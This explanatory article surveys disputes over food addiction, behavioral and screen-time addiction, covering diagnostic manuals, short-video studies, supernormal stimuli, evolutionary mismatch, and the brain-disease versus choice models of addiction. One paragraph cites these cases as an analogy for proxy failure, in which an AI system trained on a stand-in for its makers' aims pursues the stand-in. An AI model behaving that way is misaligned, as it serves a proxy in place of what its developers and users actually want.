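# Scientific disputes over food addiction, behavioral addiction and screen-time harms

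## What is claimed and what is disputed

Addiction is the persistent use of a substance, or pursuit of an activity, with impaired control and despite serious harm. Researchers disagree about whether it is a disease. A behavioral addiction is an addiction to an activity, and gambling is the standard example. For about thirty years, psychiatrists and psychologists have argued over whether people can also be addicted to video games, pornography, social media, and ultra-processed food (food made industrially, largely from refined ingredients and additives). Many people outside the field regard the matter as settled. They believe companies have learned to exploit drives that humans evolved long ago, so effectively that ordinary products now addict and harm their users.

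The dispute has reached the courts. In January 2026 a trial opened in Los Angeles in which hundreds of families accused Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube of deliberately designing addictive products, though Snap and TikTok settled just before it began. Mike Masnick objected in Techdirt's *The ‘Social Media Addiction’ Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media* (2026) that people were calling habits addictions. Arsenych reported in *‘Screens are here to stay’* (2026) that by September Meta had agreed to pay up to US$18 billion over ten years to settle a federal case about harm to children. That settlement avoided a ruling and left the scientific question unresolved.

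In November 2026 researchers called for problematic internet use, including pornography use and online shopping, to be recognized as a global health concern, according to The Irish Times' *Problematic internet use should be treated as a global health concern* (2026). "Problematic use", a more cautious term than "addiction", means use that a person controls poorly and that causes distress or impairment, whether or not it is an addiction.

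### One teenager, five claims

A fifteen-year-old girl who watches short videos for five hours a day is not unusual. Arsenych described a 2025 survey of more than 11,000 Ontario students in which a quarter spent at least five hours a day on social media, up from 11% in 2013. The US nonprofit Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17 and found that a typical teenager spends about eight hours a day on screens for entertainment. More of them watched short videos every day than did any other activity in the survey.

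A parent, a doctor or a plaintiff's lawyer might say that the girl is hooked. That could mean any of the following:

- The videos are attractive to her.
- She watches more than she wishes to.
- The watching harms her.
- She is addicted.
- Human evolution explains why.

People often offer evidence for one of these as if it supported the next, and it may not.

Five hours a day is good evidence that the videos attract her more than whatever else she could be doing, but it doesn't show what she wishes, since she may look back on the evening and be content with it. Common Sense Media found that, for most kinds of media, far more young people used them than said they enjoyed them "a lot". Some of that use may be unwanted, but the finding doesn't measure how much, because someone may watch mildly amusing videos on a bus simply because they have nothing better to do. The gap was widest for AI tools,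 which 65% of the young people used in their free time but only 11% of the teenage users enjoyed a lot. That may mean only that they use chatbots because they find them useful.

Suppose instead that she means to watch for one hour, watches for five and regrets it. She has lost time she would rather have spent differently, but her sleep, school marks and mood may be no worse than they would have been otherwise, particularly if the extra four hours replaced television. Saying that the videos harm her means comparing her life with what it would have been without them, and her viewing hours and regret are not enough to make that comparison.

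She could also be harmed without being addicted. She may sleep badly because she watches until one in the morning, but stop without difficulty once her parents keep the phone in the kitchen overnight.

Duan and colleagues measured viewing time and signs of addiction separately in a study that *JAMA Pediatrics* published in November 2026. They surveyed 10,048 people aged 10 to 18 in southern China once a year from 2022 to 2024. They defined heavy viewing as more than 180 minutes a day and measured addictive use with an eight-item questionnaire. According to Children of the Digital Age's *Short-Form Videos and Children's Mental Health* (2026), 64% of participants showed neither pattern at the first survey, 11.2% showed heavy viewing only, 14.6% addictive use only and 10.2% both. Nearly six in ten of those who scored as addicted were therefore not heavy viewers, and slightly more than half of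 the heavy viewers did not score as addicted.

Some of the most alarming recent figures for the harm claim come from the same study, in which the relative risk of a suicide attempt was 63% higher with each additional yearly survey where a participant reported both patterns. About 4% of participants reported an attempt. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study of short form video use and suicidality*, Nick Ballou, a researcher at Imperial College London, urged caution because addiction questionnaires of this kind include items about low mood, such as whether a person watches videos to relieve helplessness or depression. He said people who score high on them will therefore tend to score high on measures of suicidality, regardless of the videos' effect. The psychiatrist Joaquim Raduà added that a teenager who feels unwell may turn to videos, and that bullying or trouble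 at home could lead to both.

Some participants moved from both patterns to low levels of both. Children of the Digital Age reported that they no longer had a statistically significant excess of suicide attempts or self-injury compared with young people who had reported low levels throughout, although their emotional and behavioral difficulties remained more common. If the videos cause the harm, risk should fall when use falls. But a teenager whose depression lifts may also watch less, so the survey data fit either explanation.

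*Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (2025), a US study that followed nearly 4,300 children for four years, found a similar split between time and addictive use. High or increasing addictive use was associated with more suicidal behavior and worse mental health, but total screen time at the start was not. The study counted use as addictive when it interfered with schoolwork, home responsibilities or other activities, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center. By that standard, about half of the children showed high addictive use of mobile phones from the start, and another quarter developed increasingly addictive use. By comparison, Ulisse, Albitar and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Interventions in Behavioral Addictions*, put the prevalence of gambling disorder in the US population at 0.2 to 0.3%. The activities and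 age groups differ, but the gap is so large that the screen questionnaires most likely measure something milder than what clinicians mean by addiction.

The evolutionary claim is also separate. The girl could be addicted because watching relieves her loneliness, or because all her friends discuss the videos at school and she has little else to do. A defender can reply that loneliness and the capacity to form habits also evolved, which is true but would explain any behavior. The claim worth testing is that a particular drive, adapted to a past environment, responds more strongly to the product than to the thing it evolved for, and that this accounts for the behavior. Even if this drive does respond more strongly, it might explain only the attraction. An evolved taste for sugar could explain why people like cake, including the many who never lose control over eating it.

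People who reason about artificial intelligence cite these cases as an analogy. In their view, natural selection gave humans drives that once promoted survival and reproduction, but in a changed environment people satisfy those drives without promoting either. They expect that an AI system trained on a stand-in for what its makers want could go wrong in a similar way, a pattern known as proxy failure.

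### The criteria for addiction

Clinicians work from two manuals. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, whose fifth edition, DSM-5, appeared in 2013. The World Health Organization publishes the *International Classification of Diseases*, now in its eleventh revision, ICD-11. DSM-5 has a diagnosis of substance use disorder, with 11 criteria in four groups, but none called "addiction".

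- **Impaired control:** taking more of the substance, or taking it for longer, than intended; wanting or trying to cut down without success; spending a great deal of time obtaining, using or recovering from it; craving it.
- **Social impairment:** failing in major obligations at work, school or home; continuing despite the social or personal conflicts that the use causes; giving up important activities.
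- **Risky use:** using repeatedly where it is physically dangerous; continuing despite knowing that it causes or worsens a physical or psychological problem.
- **Tolerance and withdrawal:** needing more for the same effect, or getting less effect from the same amount; having withdrawal symptoms, or using to avoid them.

A diagnosis requires at least two of the 11 criteria within twelve months, as part of a pattern that causes clinically significant impairment or distress. Two or three criteria make the disorder mild, four or five moderate, and six or more severe. Any two are enough, so a person can be diagnosed without showing tolerance or withdrawal. In all, 2,036 combinations of criteria qualify, and two people can have the same mild disorder with no symptom in common.

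These criteria describe substance use. Researchers have applied them to other things, most directly in the Yale Food Addiction Scale, a questionnaire that assesses all 11 for eating, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The criteria don't always transfer well. Spending "a great deal of time" is a warning sign with heroin, but it fits almost any serious hobby. The girl who watches for longer than she intends and has failed to cut down would meet two criteria if they applied to videos. Whether she had a disorder would then depend on whether her watching caused impairment or distress, so the diagnosis would still rest on a claim of harm.

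### What a diagnosis does and does not establish

The two manuals treat the disputed behaviors differently.

| Behavior | DSM-5-TR | ICD-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | Full diagnosis: gambling disorder | Full diagnosis: gambling disorder |
| Video games | For further study: internet gaming disorder | Full diagnosis: gaming disorder |
| Social media | No diagnosis; not under further study | No diagnosis of its own |
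| Pornography | No diagnosis; not under further study | Can fall under a full diagnosis, compulsive sexual behavior disorder, classed as an impulse-control disorder |
| Food | No addiction diagnosis; not under further study | No addiction diagnosis |

DSM-5-TR, the 2022 text revision, is still the current American manual. The American Psychiatric Association lists its latest updates as September 2025, and the one proposal it opened for comment until April 2026 concerned autism (American Psychiatric Association, *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM-5-TR)* page). The gambling, gaming and internet entries in ICD-11 follow the position that Ulisse and colleagues described in September 2025. WBHM (2026), an Alabama public radio station, reported that the association has begun planning a successor to DSM-5-TR, an online "living document" with no strict timeline.

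A full diagnosis means that a body of specialists judged a pattern of behavior distinct and impairing enough for clinicians to identify and treat it under a common description. It gives researchers shared criteria and may give patients access to treatment. It does not show how common the condition is, or that the product would affect most users the same way. Alcohol use disorder, for example, is a full diagnosis, but most people who drink do not have it.

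A diagnosis also does not identify a known fault in the brain. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) describes biologically grounded categories as a goal for the manual. The current categories are based mainly on what patients report and clinicians observe.

A high score on a questionnaire is not a diagnosis either. The American Psychiatric Association's *DSM-5-TR Update* (2022) warns against applying the diagnostic criteria in "a rigid cookbook fashion" and reserves them for people with clinical training. People can also be wrong when they believe they are addicted. *Evaluation and treatment of compulsive sexual behavior* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the ICD-11 criteria, which exclude anyone whose distress comes entirely from moral disapproval of their own sexual behavior. Someone who occasionally watches pornography and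 feels great shame about it does not qualify because of that shame alone.

Since 2013, DSM-5 has listed internet gaming disorder as a condition "for further study", a label for proposed conditions that need more research before clinicians adopt them as full diagnoses. The World Health Organization included gaming disorder in ICD-11 in 2018. The two descriptions differ, so the same player could fit one and not the other. Ulisse and colleagues noted that the DSM-5 criteria include withdrawal, tolerance, deception and the use of games as an escape, none of which ICD-11 requires.

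Absence from a diagnostic manual is weak evidence that a condition does not exist, because the standard for entry has varied. *Now is the time to recognize and respond to addiction*, which argues for recognizing addiction to ultra-processed food, points out that caffeine use disorder became a condition for further study on the basis of nine cross-sectional studies of small clinical samples. Food addiction has a much larger literature but no such listing, which the University of Michigan's *Ultraprocessed food addiction is a public health crisis* (2025) calls a double standard. The comparison does show inconsistency, but a sceptic could conclude that the caffeine listing was premature.

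### How researchers express the size of an effect

Much of the argument about harm concerns size, and three measures recur in it.

- **Correlation (r)** runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two measures follow a straight line together; if screen time and distress correlate at r = 0.10, heavier users report slightly more distress on average, with a great many exceptions.
- **Variance explained** is the square of r, the share of the differences between people on one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so an r of 0.10 explains 1%.
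- **Standardized difference (d)** is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread; at d = 0.2, the average member of the higher group scores above about 58% of the lower group.

*Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* reports that children with high addictive use of video games scored 2.03 points higher for internalizing symptoms, such as anxiety and low mood, than children with low addictive use. One standard deviation on the scale is ten points, so the difference is about d = 0.2, or an r of about 0.10 for two groups of equal size.

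## Supernormal stimuli and the charge of untested evolutionary stories

Experiments on animals gave rise to the idea that a drive can respond more strongly to an imitation than to the thing it evolved for. From the 1930s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his students offered birds, fish and insects dummies that exaggerated some natural feature, and the animals often preferred the dummy. Tinbergen called such an object a supernormal stimulus. The psychologist Deirdre Barrett retells several cases in *Supernormal Stimuli*. Birds whose own eggs were small and pale blue chose to sit on huge, vividly blue plaster eggs with black spots. Male sticklebacks left a real rival alone and attacked a model with a redder belly.

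### What later researchers found in the gull colony

Tinbergen's best-known work concerns herring gull chicks, which peck at a red patch on the parent's yellow bill. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) pointed out that in the data Tinbergen published in 1948, the chicks pecked more at a model with a black patch than at the red one, although many authors cite the work as proof that the chicks prefer red. Tinbergen later blamed this result on having shown the red model more often than the others. He adjusted the figures but never ran the corrected experiment. In a companion paper, whose abstract Machteld (2013) reproduced, ten Cate found that later descriptions of the study departed more and more from the original data.

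ten Cate and colleagues ran both versions with replicas of the original models. When they showed the red model more often than the rest, the chicks lost interest in it and did not peck at it most. When they showed all the models equally often, red came first. Tinbergen had correctly guessed the result of an experiment he never did.

In 1950, Tinbergen and Perdeck reported a supernormal stimulus for gull chicks, which pecked faster at a thin red rod with three white bands than at a parent's bill with its normal red patch. They suggested that a hatchling crouching in the nest first sees the bill from below, so that it looks long and narrow like the rod. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested this adaptive explanation on 31 chicks from an incubator, about a day old on average, and found little support for it. The white bands attracted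 the chicks most, by a wide margin, and no gull has such bands on its bill. Chicks also preferred food that shared features with the rod, so they may have taken the rod for something like a segmented worm. Ross-Smith could not rule out that the preference, though real, is an accidental by-product of the chick's nervous system.

Exaggerating a feature does not always strengthen an animal's response, and sometimes weakens it. Tinbergen's pupil Baerends made about two hundred fake eggs and replaced real eggs with them in a gull colony on the island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, the gulls responded to size and shape but little to color or spots. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, researchers played the begging calls of cuckoo chicks to nesting barn swallows. They expected the parents to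 bring more food, but the females brought no more and the males brought less.

### Peak shift

An animal can also prefer an exaggerated stimulus without any instinct dedicated to it. Psychologists produce such preferences by ordinary training. They reward a pigeon for responding to a light of one color, teach it not to respond to a similar color, and then show it a range of colors. In an effect called peak shift, the pigeon often responds most to a new color that is slightly further from the unrewarded color than the rewarded one is.

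The standard explanation, which *When time matters* credits to Spence, is a subtraction. Reward creates a tendency to respond that is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and fades on either side, and non-reward creates an opposing tendency around the unrewarded stimulus. Suppose an animal gets food for choosing objects of size 5 and nothing for size 4. Let the tendency to respond be a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve centered at 5, with a height of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Let the opposing tendency have the same shape, half the height and its center at 4. The net response to an object of size x is then

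R(x) = exp(−(x − 5)²/2) − ½ exp(−(x − 4)²/2)

| Size | Tendency to respond | Opposing tendency | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 5.3 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |

The net response peaks near 5.3, a size that never brought food. Moving from 5 to 5.3 reduces the animal's tendency to respond by about 0.04 and the opposition by about 0.09.

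The gain is small, though, and disappears by size 6. *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution* (Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj, 2005) accordingly describes the preference as directional but limited. The preference also depends on the two training stimuli being similar. If the unrewarded size is 1 instead of 4, the peak moves back to within a thousandth of 5. If sizes 4 and 6 both go unrewarded, the opposing curves cancel and the peak stays at 5.

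This arithmetic predicts animals' behavior only roughly. In *Olfactory experience shapes the evaluation of odour similarity in ants*, adding the two curves accounted for only part of the ants' behavior. Bumblebees in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* showed a weak shift. According to *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, people show the shift mainly when something prevents them from working out a rule such as "choose the larger one".

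Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed experiments on animals from insects to humans in *A century of generalization* and concluded that peak shift and supernormal stimulation do not differ in principle. They found the same patterns in learned and inherited responses. The patterns depended instead on how the stimuli differed. When stimuli differ in the arrangement of a constant amount of stimulation, the strongest response is to a stimulus close to the familiar one, and it is not much stronger than the response to the familiar stimulus itself. When they differ in intensity, the response often keeps rising, so an unfamiliar stimulus can draw a considerably stronger response than the familiar one. Sweetness and loudness are intensities that a manufacturer can increase.

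A chick hatched in an incubator has had almost no chance to learn, so learning cannot explain why it pecks at the rod. But an adult who prefers cola to fruit has had decades to learn, so the preference could come from an inherited taste or from a childhood in which sweet things were treats and bland things were not. Researchers cannot determine which from a survey of what adults like.

### Barrett's argument, premise by premise

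Barrett applied Tinbergen's concept to people. She argues that human instincts for food, sex and the defense of territory developed for life on the savannah, and that people now manufacture imitations more attractive than anything found there. Her examples include candy, French fries, pornography, television and video games. She partly blames such stimuli for obesity, addiction to television and games, and the scale of twentieth-century wars. But she thinks that people, unlike Tinbergen's birds, can recognize the trap and use self-control.

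For any one product, the argument needs four premises:

- People have an evolved preference for some feature.
- The product has more of that feature than anything in the ancestral environment.
- This excess causes the stronger response.
- The response does harm.

Andreas De Block and Bart Du Laing examined this borrowing from ethology, the biological study of animal behavior, in 2010. Tinbergen and Konrad Lorenz had based the concept on a theory that a simple cue, the "sign stimulus", acts on an "innate releasing mechanism", which sets off a "fixed action pattern". De Block and Du Laing point out that ethologists have since discarded most of these notions, while many evolutionary psychologists still rely on them. A claim about an evolved preference therefore needs new support, and they restate it as a claim about mental mechanisms specialized for one kind of problem. Such a mechanism is easy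 to believe in for food, but it is hard even to say what the preference would be for in the case of television, since it might be faces, stories, movement or company.

It is not always obvious whether a product exceeds the range our ancestors encountered. Honey, which people gathered long before farming, contains several times as much sugar by weight as a soft drink. The soft drink's low price and constant availability are newer than its sweetness. Similarly, the quantity and variety of pornography may be more clearly new than any exaggeration in a single image.

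If people consume more of a product because it is cheap and close by, the product's exaggerated features may contribute little. De Block and Du Laing concede that overeating, the standard example, may be a poor one, because it could result from the mechanisms that control appetite rather than from a preference for sweeter or fattier food. In *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?*, Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023) reject the simplest version of the story, in which humans have an unregulated appetite for sugar and fat because both were once scarce. Researchers have known for decades that psychological mechanisms regulate sugar consumption, and obesity in Western countries mainly affects the poor, especially poor women, although richer people can buy whatever food they like. Nettle and Scott-Phillips think this pattern fits a different evolutionary account, in which food choice and metabolism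 respond to how available and predictable food is.

De Block and Du Laing also argue that exploiting a bias works differently in a species with culture. A gull encounters a giant egg only if an experimenter provides one, but people invent the products that exploit their own biases. They also teach each other to want or refuse these products, and they tax or ban them, so the same inherited bias could produce quite different behavior in two societies.

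Evolutionary reasoning helps least with the premise about harm, which needs its own evidence about health.

### Just-so stories and the reply

The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made a general complaint about such arguments in 1979. They said that evolutionary biologists accepted adaptive explanations merely because they were plausible and consistent with natural selection, and neglected equally plausible alternatives. Gould had already compared such explanations to Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories*, which tell children how animals got their traits. Their main objection was that no evidence seemed able to refute an adaptive explanation.

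Barrett's thesis is open to this complaint. Her list includes sugary drinks, stuffed animals with huge eyes and speeches about menacing enemies, and almost any popular product could seemingly be added. If an exaggerated product fails to sell, a defender can always say it exaggerated the wrong feature.

Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable*, answer the general charge by citing hypotheses that researchers tested and refuted. One held that women's mate preferences shift around ovulation, as part of a strategy of seeking different things from different men. Another explained rape by men's lack of access to mates. A third held that male homosexuality evolved because gay men help their relatives. The paper sets two conditions for a fair test. The prediction must be concrete enough that evidence researchers can feasibly collect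 could contradict it, and it must follow so closely from the hypothesis that if the prediction is false, the hypothesis must be false too.

They are right that evolutionary hypotheses are not inherently untestable. But this gives Barrett's argument little support, because none of their three examples concerns food, pornography or screens, and they accept that a vague hypothesis can pass almost any test. They may also exaggerate the opposition. They cite a survey of 111 academics as worrying, but average agreement that the field's theories are unfalsifiable was 2.89 on a five-point scale, slightly below the midpoint.

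What would a good case look like? *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (2024) sets out criteria for evolutionary mismatch, meaning harm that arises because a trait evolved in an environment unlike the present one. Researchers should:

- identify the population and a trait that it inherits;
- show that the trait existed in the ancestral environment, and what it did for survival and reproduction there;
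- show that it damages fitness or well-being in the new environment;
- find the mechanism that links the trait to the damage.

The model case is a study of water insects that lay their eggs on solar panels. Horváth and colleagues proposed that the insects find ponds by the polarized light that water reflects. They measured the light from panels and from water, and ran choice experiments in which the insects preferred the panels. When they added white, non-polarizing borders to the panels, the attraction fell 10- to 26-fold, which showed that polarized light was responsible.

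Researchers cannot breed humans to be indifferent to sugar, so evidence about people will usually be weaker than evidence about insects. *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* treats "just-so story" as another name for an untested hypothesis and urges researchers to test such hypotheses. For television and pornography, Barrett offers an analogy with animals, whereas the insect researchers had an experiment.

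### A test on people: fat with carbohydrate

Experiments with food can come closer to Tinbergen's method, because an experimenter can vary one feature and hold others steady. Many processed foods are rich in both fat and carbohydrate, a combination rare in nature, though found in human milk. In *Supra-Additive Effects of Combining Fat and Carbohydrate on Food Reward*, DiFeliceantonio, Coppin and colleagues (2018) had volunteers bid for snacks in an auction while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The volunteers offered more for snacks that combined fat and carbohydrate than for equally familiar, equally liked snacks that had the same number of calories but got most of them from one of the two. Responses to the combination in the striatum, a region involved in valuing rewards, were also greater than the sum of the separate effects of fat and carbohydrate.

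Perszyk, Hutelin and colleagues (2021), in *Fat and Carbohydrate Interact to Potentiate Food Reward in Healthy Weight*, used the original data to calculate moderate to large effect sizes, d = 0.54 against the fatty snacks and d = 1.10 against the carbohydrate ones. They based these on the differences between each person's own bids.

According to Medical Xpress (2018), the original team theorized that fat and carbohydrate together set off an effect that human physiology has not evolved to handle. They pointed to rodents, which stay at a steady weight with free access to either nutrient alone but gain weight quickly with both. In *Snack food intake in ad libitum fed rats*, well-fed rats ate about as much of a fat and carbohydrate mixture as they did of potato chips, and less of either nutrient alone. Marketing cannot be the whole explanation, because rats are not exposed to it.

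Perszyk and colleagues, a group that included two of the original researchers, repeated the auction in Connecticut with 30 people of healthy weight and 30 who were overweight or obese. Participants could bid up to five dollars for each of 36 snacks, pictured in 120-calorie portions. In the healthy-weight group, combining fat and carbohydrate again raised bids by more than their separate effects would predict. But those participants bid significantly more for combined snacks than for carbohydrate ones, and not significantly more than for fatty ones. The overweight group showed no reliable effect of nutrient type, which makes it harder to use the effect to explain obesity. Perszyk and colleagues suggest that diet or metabolic changes may have weakened the signals from gut to brain. This is possible, but they measured each person at only one point in time, so they cannot show what came first.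 They also warn that the effect may matter little in real shops, where price and taste vary too.

Food Ingredients First reported that pandemic restrictions forced Peter Rogers and colleagues at Bristol to work online, where 224 volunteers rated pictures of familiar foods, with about a third of them rating a set that varied in the ratio of carbohydrate to fat. According to the University of Bristol's *New research finds that ultra-processed foods taste no better than less processed*, people liked and desired foods more when carbohydrate and fat were more evenly balanced, and they also preferred foods with a more intense taste. Ultra-processed foods scored no higher than other foods. The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle (2024), in *The pushback on ultra-processed*, stressed that the study was only virtual. Ratings of pictures are weaker evidence about eating than trials that feed people ultra-processed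 diets. In the auctions, by contrast, combining fat and carbohydrate raised bids without raising liking. In later surveys of liking and overeating, the ratio of carbohydrate to fat did not improve predictions once researchers had accounted for the foods' other nutritional characteristics.

Rogers's evolutionary explanation differs from the auction team's. He thinks people value foods that supply many calories for how filling they are. According to the University of Bristol, he considers this adaptive where food supplies are uncertain or seasonal, because it helps people build up fat while food is plentiful. On his account, the preference is working as it evolved to, but in a place where food never runs short. The auction team instead proposes that the body is receiving two signals at once that it cannot handle together. Both explanations fit the higher bids. Comparing snacks that are equally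 filling as well as equal in calories could help distinguish them, since Rogers's explanation implies that the advantage of the combination should then shrink. His group is now testing the idea in several countries.

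## Is addiction a brain disease or a disorder of choice?

People who bid more for a snack that combines fat and carbohydrate want it more, but the auctions give no evidence that they couldn't give it up. Addiction involves impaired control, and scientists disagree about what that impairment is, even for heroin and alcohol. Their answers bear on how much any product could control a person's behavior.

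### The brain disease model

In 1997 Alan Leshner, then director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, declared that addiction is a brain disease. *Addiction and Moralization* quotes the institute's definition of addiction as "a chronic, relapsing brain disease" in which people compulsively seek and use drugs despite harmful consequences. The institute considers it a brain disease because drugs change the brain's structure and how it works, sometimes for a long time.

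Nora Volkow, who became the institute's director in 2003, helped develop the model. *Reevaluating the brain disease model of addiction* (Blithikioti, Fried and colleagues, 2025) recounts that proponents traced compulsive use to a genetic susceptibility combined with changes that drugs cause in brain regions involved in reward, impulse control and negative emotion. They compared addiction to heart failure, with the brain as the diseased organ. *The Impaired Response Inhibition and Salience Attribution Model of Drug Addiction* (Ceceli, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a current version, in which sights and situations associated with the drug gain so much value that they overpower other rewards, while the ability to hold back weakens, especially when the drug is near.

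Heilig, MacKillop and colleagues (2021) give the fullest recent defense of the brain disease view in *Addiction as a brain disease revised*. They accept that no scan can diagnose addiction, that many of the brain differences also occur in other psychiatric disorders, and that most addicted people can choose well much of the time. But they argue that addiction makes harmful choices more likely even when better options are available, producing "a shift of prevailing choices that nevertheless can kill".

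Heilig and colleagues argue that critics hold addiction to a standard that other illnesses would not meet, since doctors do not diagnose schizophrenia or migraine from a scan either. They use "disease" as an agreed, practical label for a cluster of damaging changes in the body and the accompanying loss of functioning. The label is useful if it identifies people who benefit from treatment, and people with opioid addiction benefit a great deal. They add that genes account for about half of the variation in risk of alcohol addiction.

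### The choice model

Gene Heyman, a psychologist at Boston College, accepts that drugs change the brain and that addiction is partly heritable. But he argues in *Addiction and Choice* (2013) that all behavior, including voluntary behavior, has a biological basis, and that religious and political beliefs are heritable too. He thinks addiction results from the ordinary ways people and animals make choices, which can settle into a pattern that leaves them worse off.

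One of these is hyperbolic discounting. People value a reward less the longer they must wait for it, and the value falls steeply over the first days of waiting and slowly after that. A common formula is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the reward's value when it arrives, D is the delay and k measures impatience. Take a woman with k = 1 per day who is thinking about getting drunk on Friday, which she would value at 50. If she stays sober she will have a good Monday at work, which she would value at 100.

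| Day of decision | Value of drinking on Friday | Value of a good Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday before | 50 / 5 = 10.0 | 100 / 8 = 12.5 |
| Wednesday | 50 / 3 = 16.7 | 100 / 6 = 16.7 |
| Friday | 50 / 1 = 50.0 | 100 / 4 = 25.0 |

On the Monday before, she sincerely plans to stay sober. By Friday she prefers to drink, although she has learned nothing new. If rewards instead lost a fixed percentage of their value for each day of delay, the ratio between the two options' values would stay the same all week, and she would not change her mind.

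Heyman also relies on melioration, the tendency to choose whatever is better at the moment and ignore its effect on later options. Suppose a day without a drug is worth 10 and a day with it is worth 12, but each day of drug use in the past ten takes 0.5 off today's value, whether or not the drug is taken today. Taking the drug always looks better by 2. Yet someone who takes it daily ends up with days worth 7, while an abstainer has days worth 10. If the daily user quits, the first day without the drug is worth only 5, and the days are not worth more than 7 until the sixth.

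Heyman cites experiments in which heavy drug users, including former ones, were more likely than other people to choose in this shortsighted way. That fits his account, but such comparisons can't show whether shortsighted choice led to the drug use or resulted from it.

### How many people recover

Natural recovery means lasting remission from addiction without formal treatment. If addiction were always chronic, natural recovery should be rare. In *Quitting Drugs* (2013), Heyman tested this with four national US surveys from the early 1980s to the early 2000s, each with between about 8,000 and 43,000 participants. The interviewers sought a cross-section of the population, including people who had never been treated, and asked about past and present symptoms. Heyman calculated what share of the people who had ever met the criteria for a drug disorder had not met them in the past year.

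The share of people in remission was 57% in the first survey and 76%, 83% and 81% in the three later ones. The first survey counted people as remitted only if they had no symptoms, and it also included milder drug problems. The later surveys allowed one or two symptoms, so remission did not have to mean abstinence.

Participants in the largest survey also reported when their problems began and ended. In *Probability and predictors of remission from life-time nicotine, alcohol, cannabis or cocaine* (2011), Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used these answers to estimate how long dependence lasts. The ten-year figures below come from Heyman, who used the same data.

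| Substance | People ever dependent in the sample | Time until half had remitted | Remitted within 10 years | Estimated lifetime remission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | 408 | 5 years | 79% | 99.2% |
| Cannabis | 530 | 6 years | 69% | 97.2% |
| Alcohol | 4,781 | 14 years | 40% | 90.6% |
| Nicotine | 6,937 | 26 years | 20% | 83.7% |

Heyman found that the yearly chance of quitting barely changed with how long people had been dependent. About 16% of those still dependent on cocaine quit each year, whether after two years or ten. This counts against the idea that drugs progressively damage the capacity to stop, but does not rule it out. Mounting debts and health problems could push long-term users to quit even as brain changes made it harder, and few cocaine users remained in the later years of the data.

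Most of these people probably recovered without professional help, though the surveys do not prove it. In the first survey, 57% of people with a drug disorder recovered, and only 30% had ever mentioned their drug use to a health specialist. So at least 27%, just under half of those who recovered, did so without ever mentioning it to one.

American soldiers who became dependent on opiates in Vietnam are the best-known case in this debate. In follow-ups by the sociologist Lee Robins and later researchers, 95% were in remission after one year, 88% after three and 96% after twenty-four, and urine or hair tests supported their reports. Among the 6% who had treatment, nearly 70% relapsed within a year, compared with less than 12% of the rest, most likely because the worst cases sought treatment. The soldiers had left the place where they became addicted, so their recovery is better evidence that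 surroundings matter than that quitting is easy.

Quitting is associated with factors similar to those associated with other major decisions. Heyman lists marriage, more schooling, higher income, fear of arrest, and wanting the respect of one's children. People with other psychiatric disorders are less likely to quit. Half of white Americans dependent on cocaine had remitted after about three years, while it took eight years for half of Black Americans to do so. These are correlations, and the causation may run the other way. For example, a man who is already drinking less may find it easier to marry.

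Newer figures are consistent with this. SAMHSA (2026), the US agency for substance use and mental health, reported that 30.6 million American adults thought they had ever had a problem with alcohol or drugs, and 73.0% of them considered themselves recovered or in recovery. Both the problems and the recoveries were self-reported. Only 16.0% of people who needed treatment in the past year received any. Schooling does not predict recovery here as it does in Heyman's list. In SAMHSA's *Recovery from a Drug or Alcohol Use Problem* (2025), college graduates were less likely than high school graduates to call themselves recovered or in recovery (67.6% against 75.6%). The question covers mild problems as well as addiction, which may explain some of the difference.

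### Whom the surveys miss, and what people remember

Household surveys are a poor way to find the most severely addicted people. SAMHSA's household survey leaves out people in jail and homeless people outside shelters. *Comparison of heroin and fentanyl use in US nationally representative surveys* reports that 0.52% of adults in that survey had used heroin or illicit fentanyl in the past year, compared with 1.05% in another survey that people chose to join. The volunteers may have been unusual, but a gap that large suggests that the household survey misses many users.

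Heyman calculated how much the people surveys miss could change the remission rate. Suppose the surveys found 100 people who had ever been addicted, 80 of whom had quit, and missed another 25. The remission rate would fall from 80% to 64% if none of those 25 had quit, and to 74% if half had. For the rate to fall to 20%, the surveys would have to have missed 300 people for every 100 they found, and none of those 300 could have quit. Even allowing for the people surveys miss, then, most people who become addicted to illegal drugs in general eventually quit.

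Opioids may be an exception. Heilig and colleagues point out that the analysis by substance left them out. People with opioid addiction die at about 15 times the rate of the general population, and fewer than 30% of the survivors are stably abstinent after 10 to 30 years. Heyman replies that long follow-ups usually begin with people in treatment, who have worse prospects than most.

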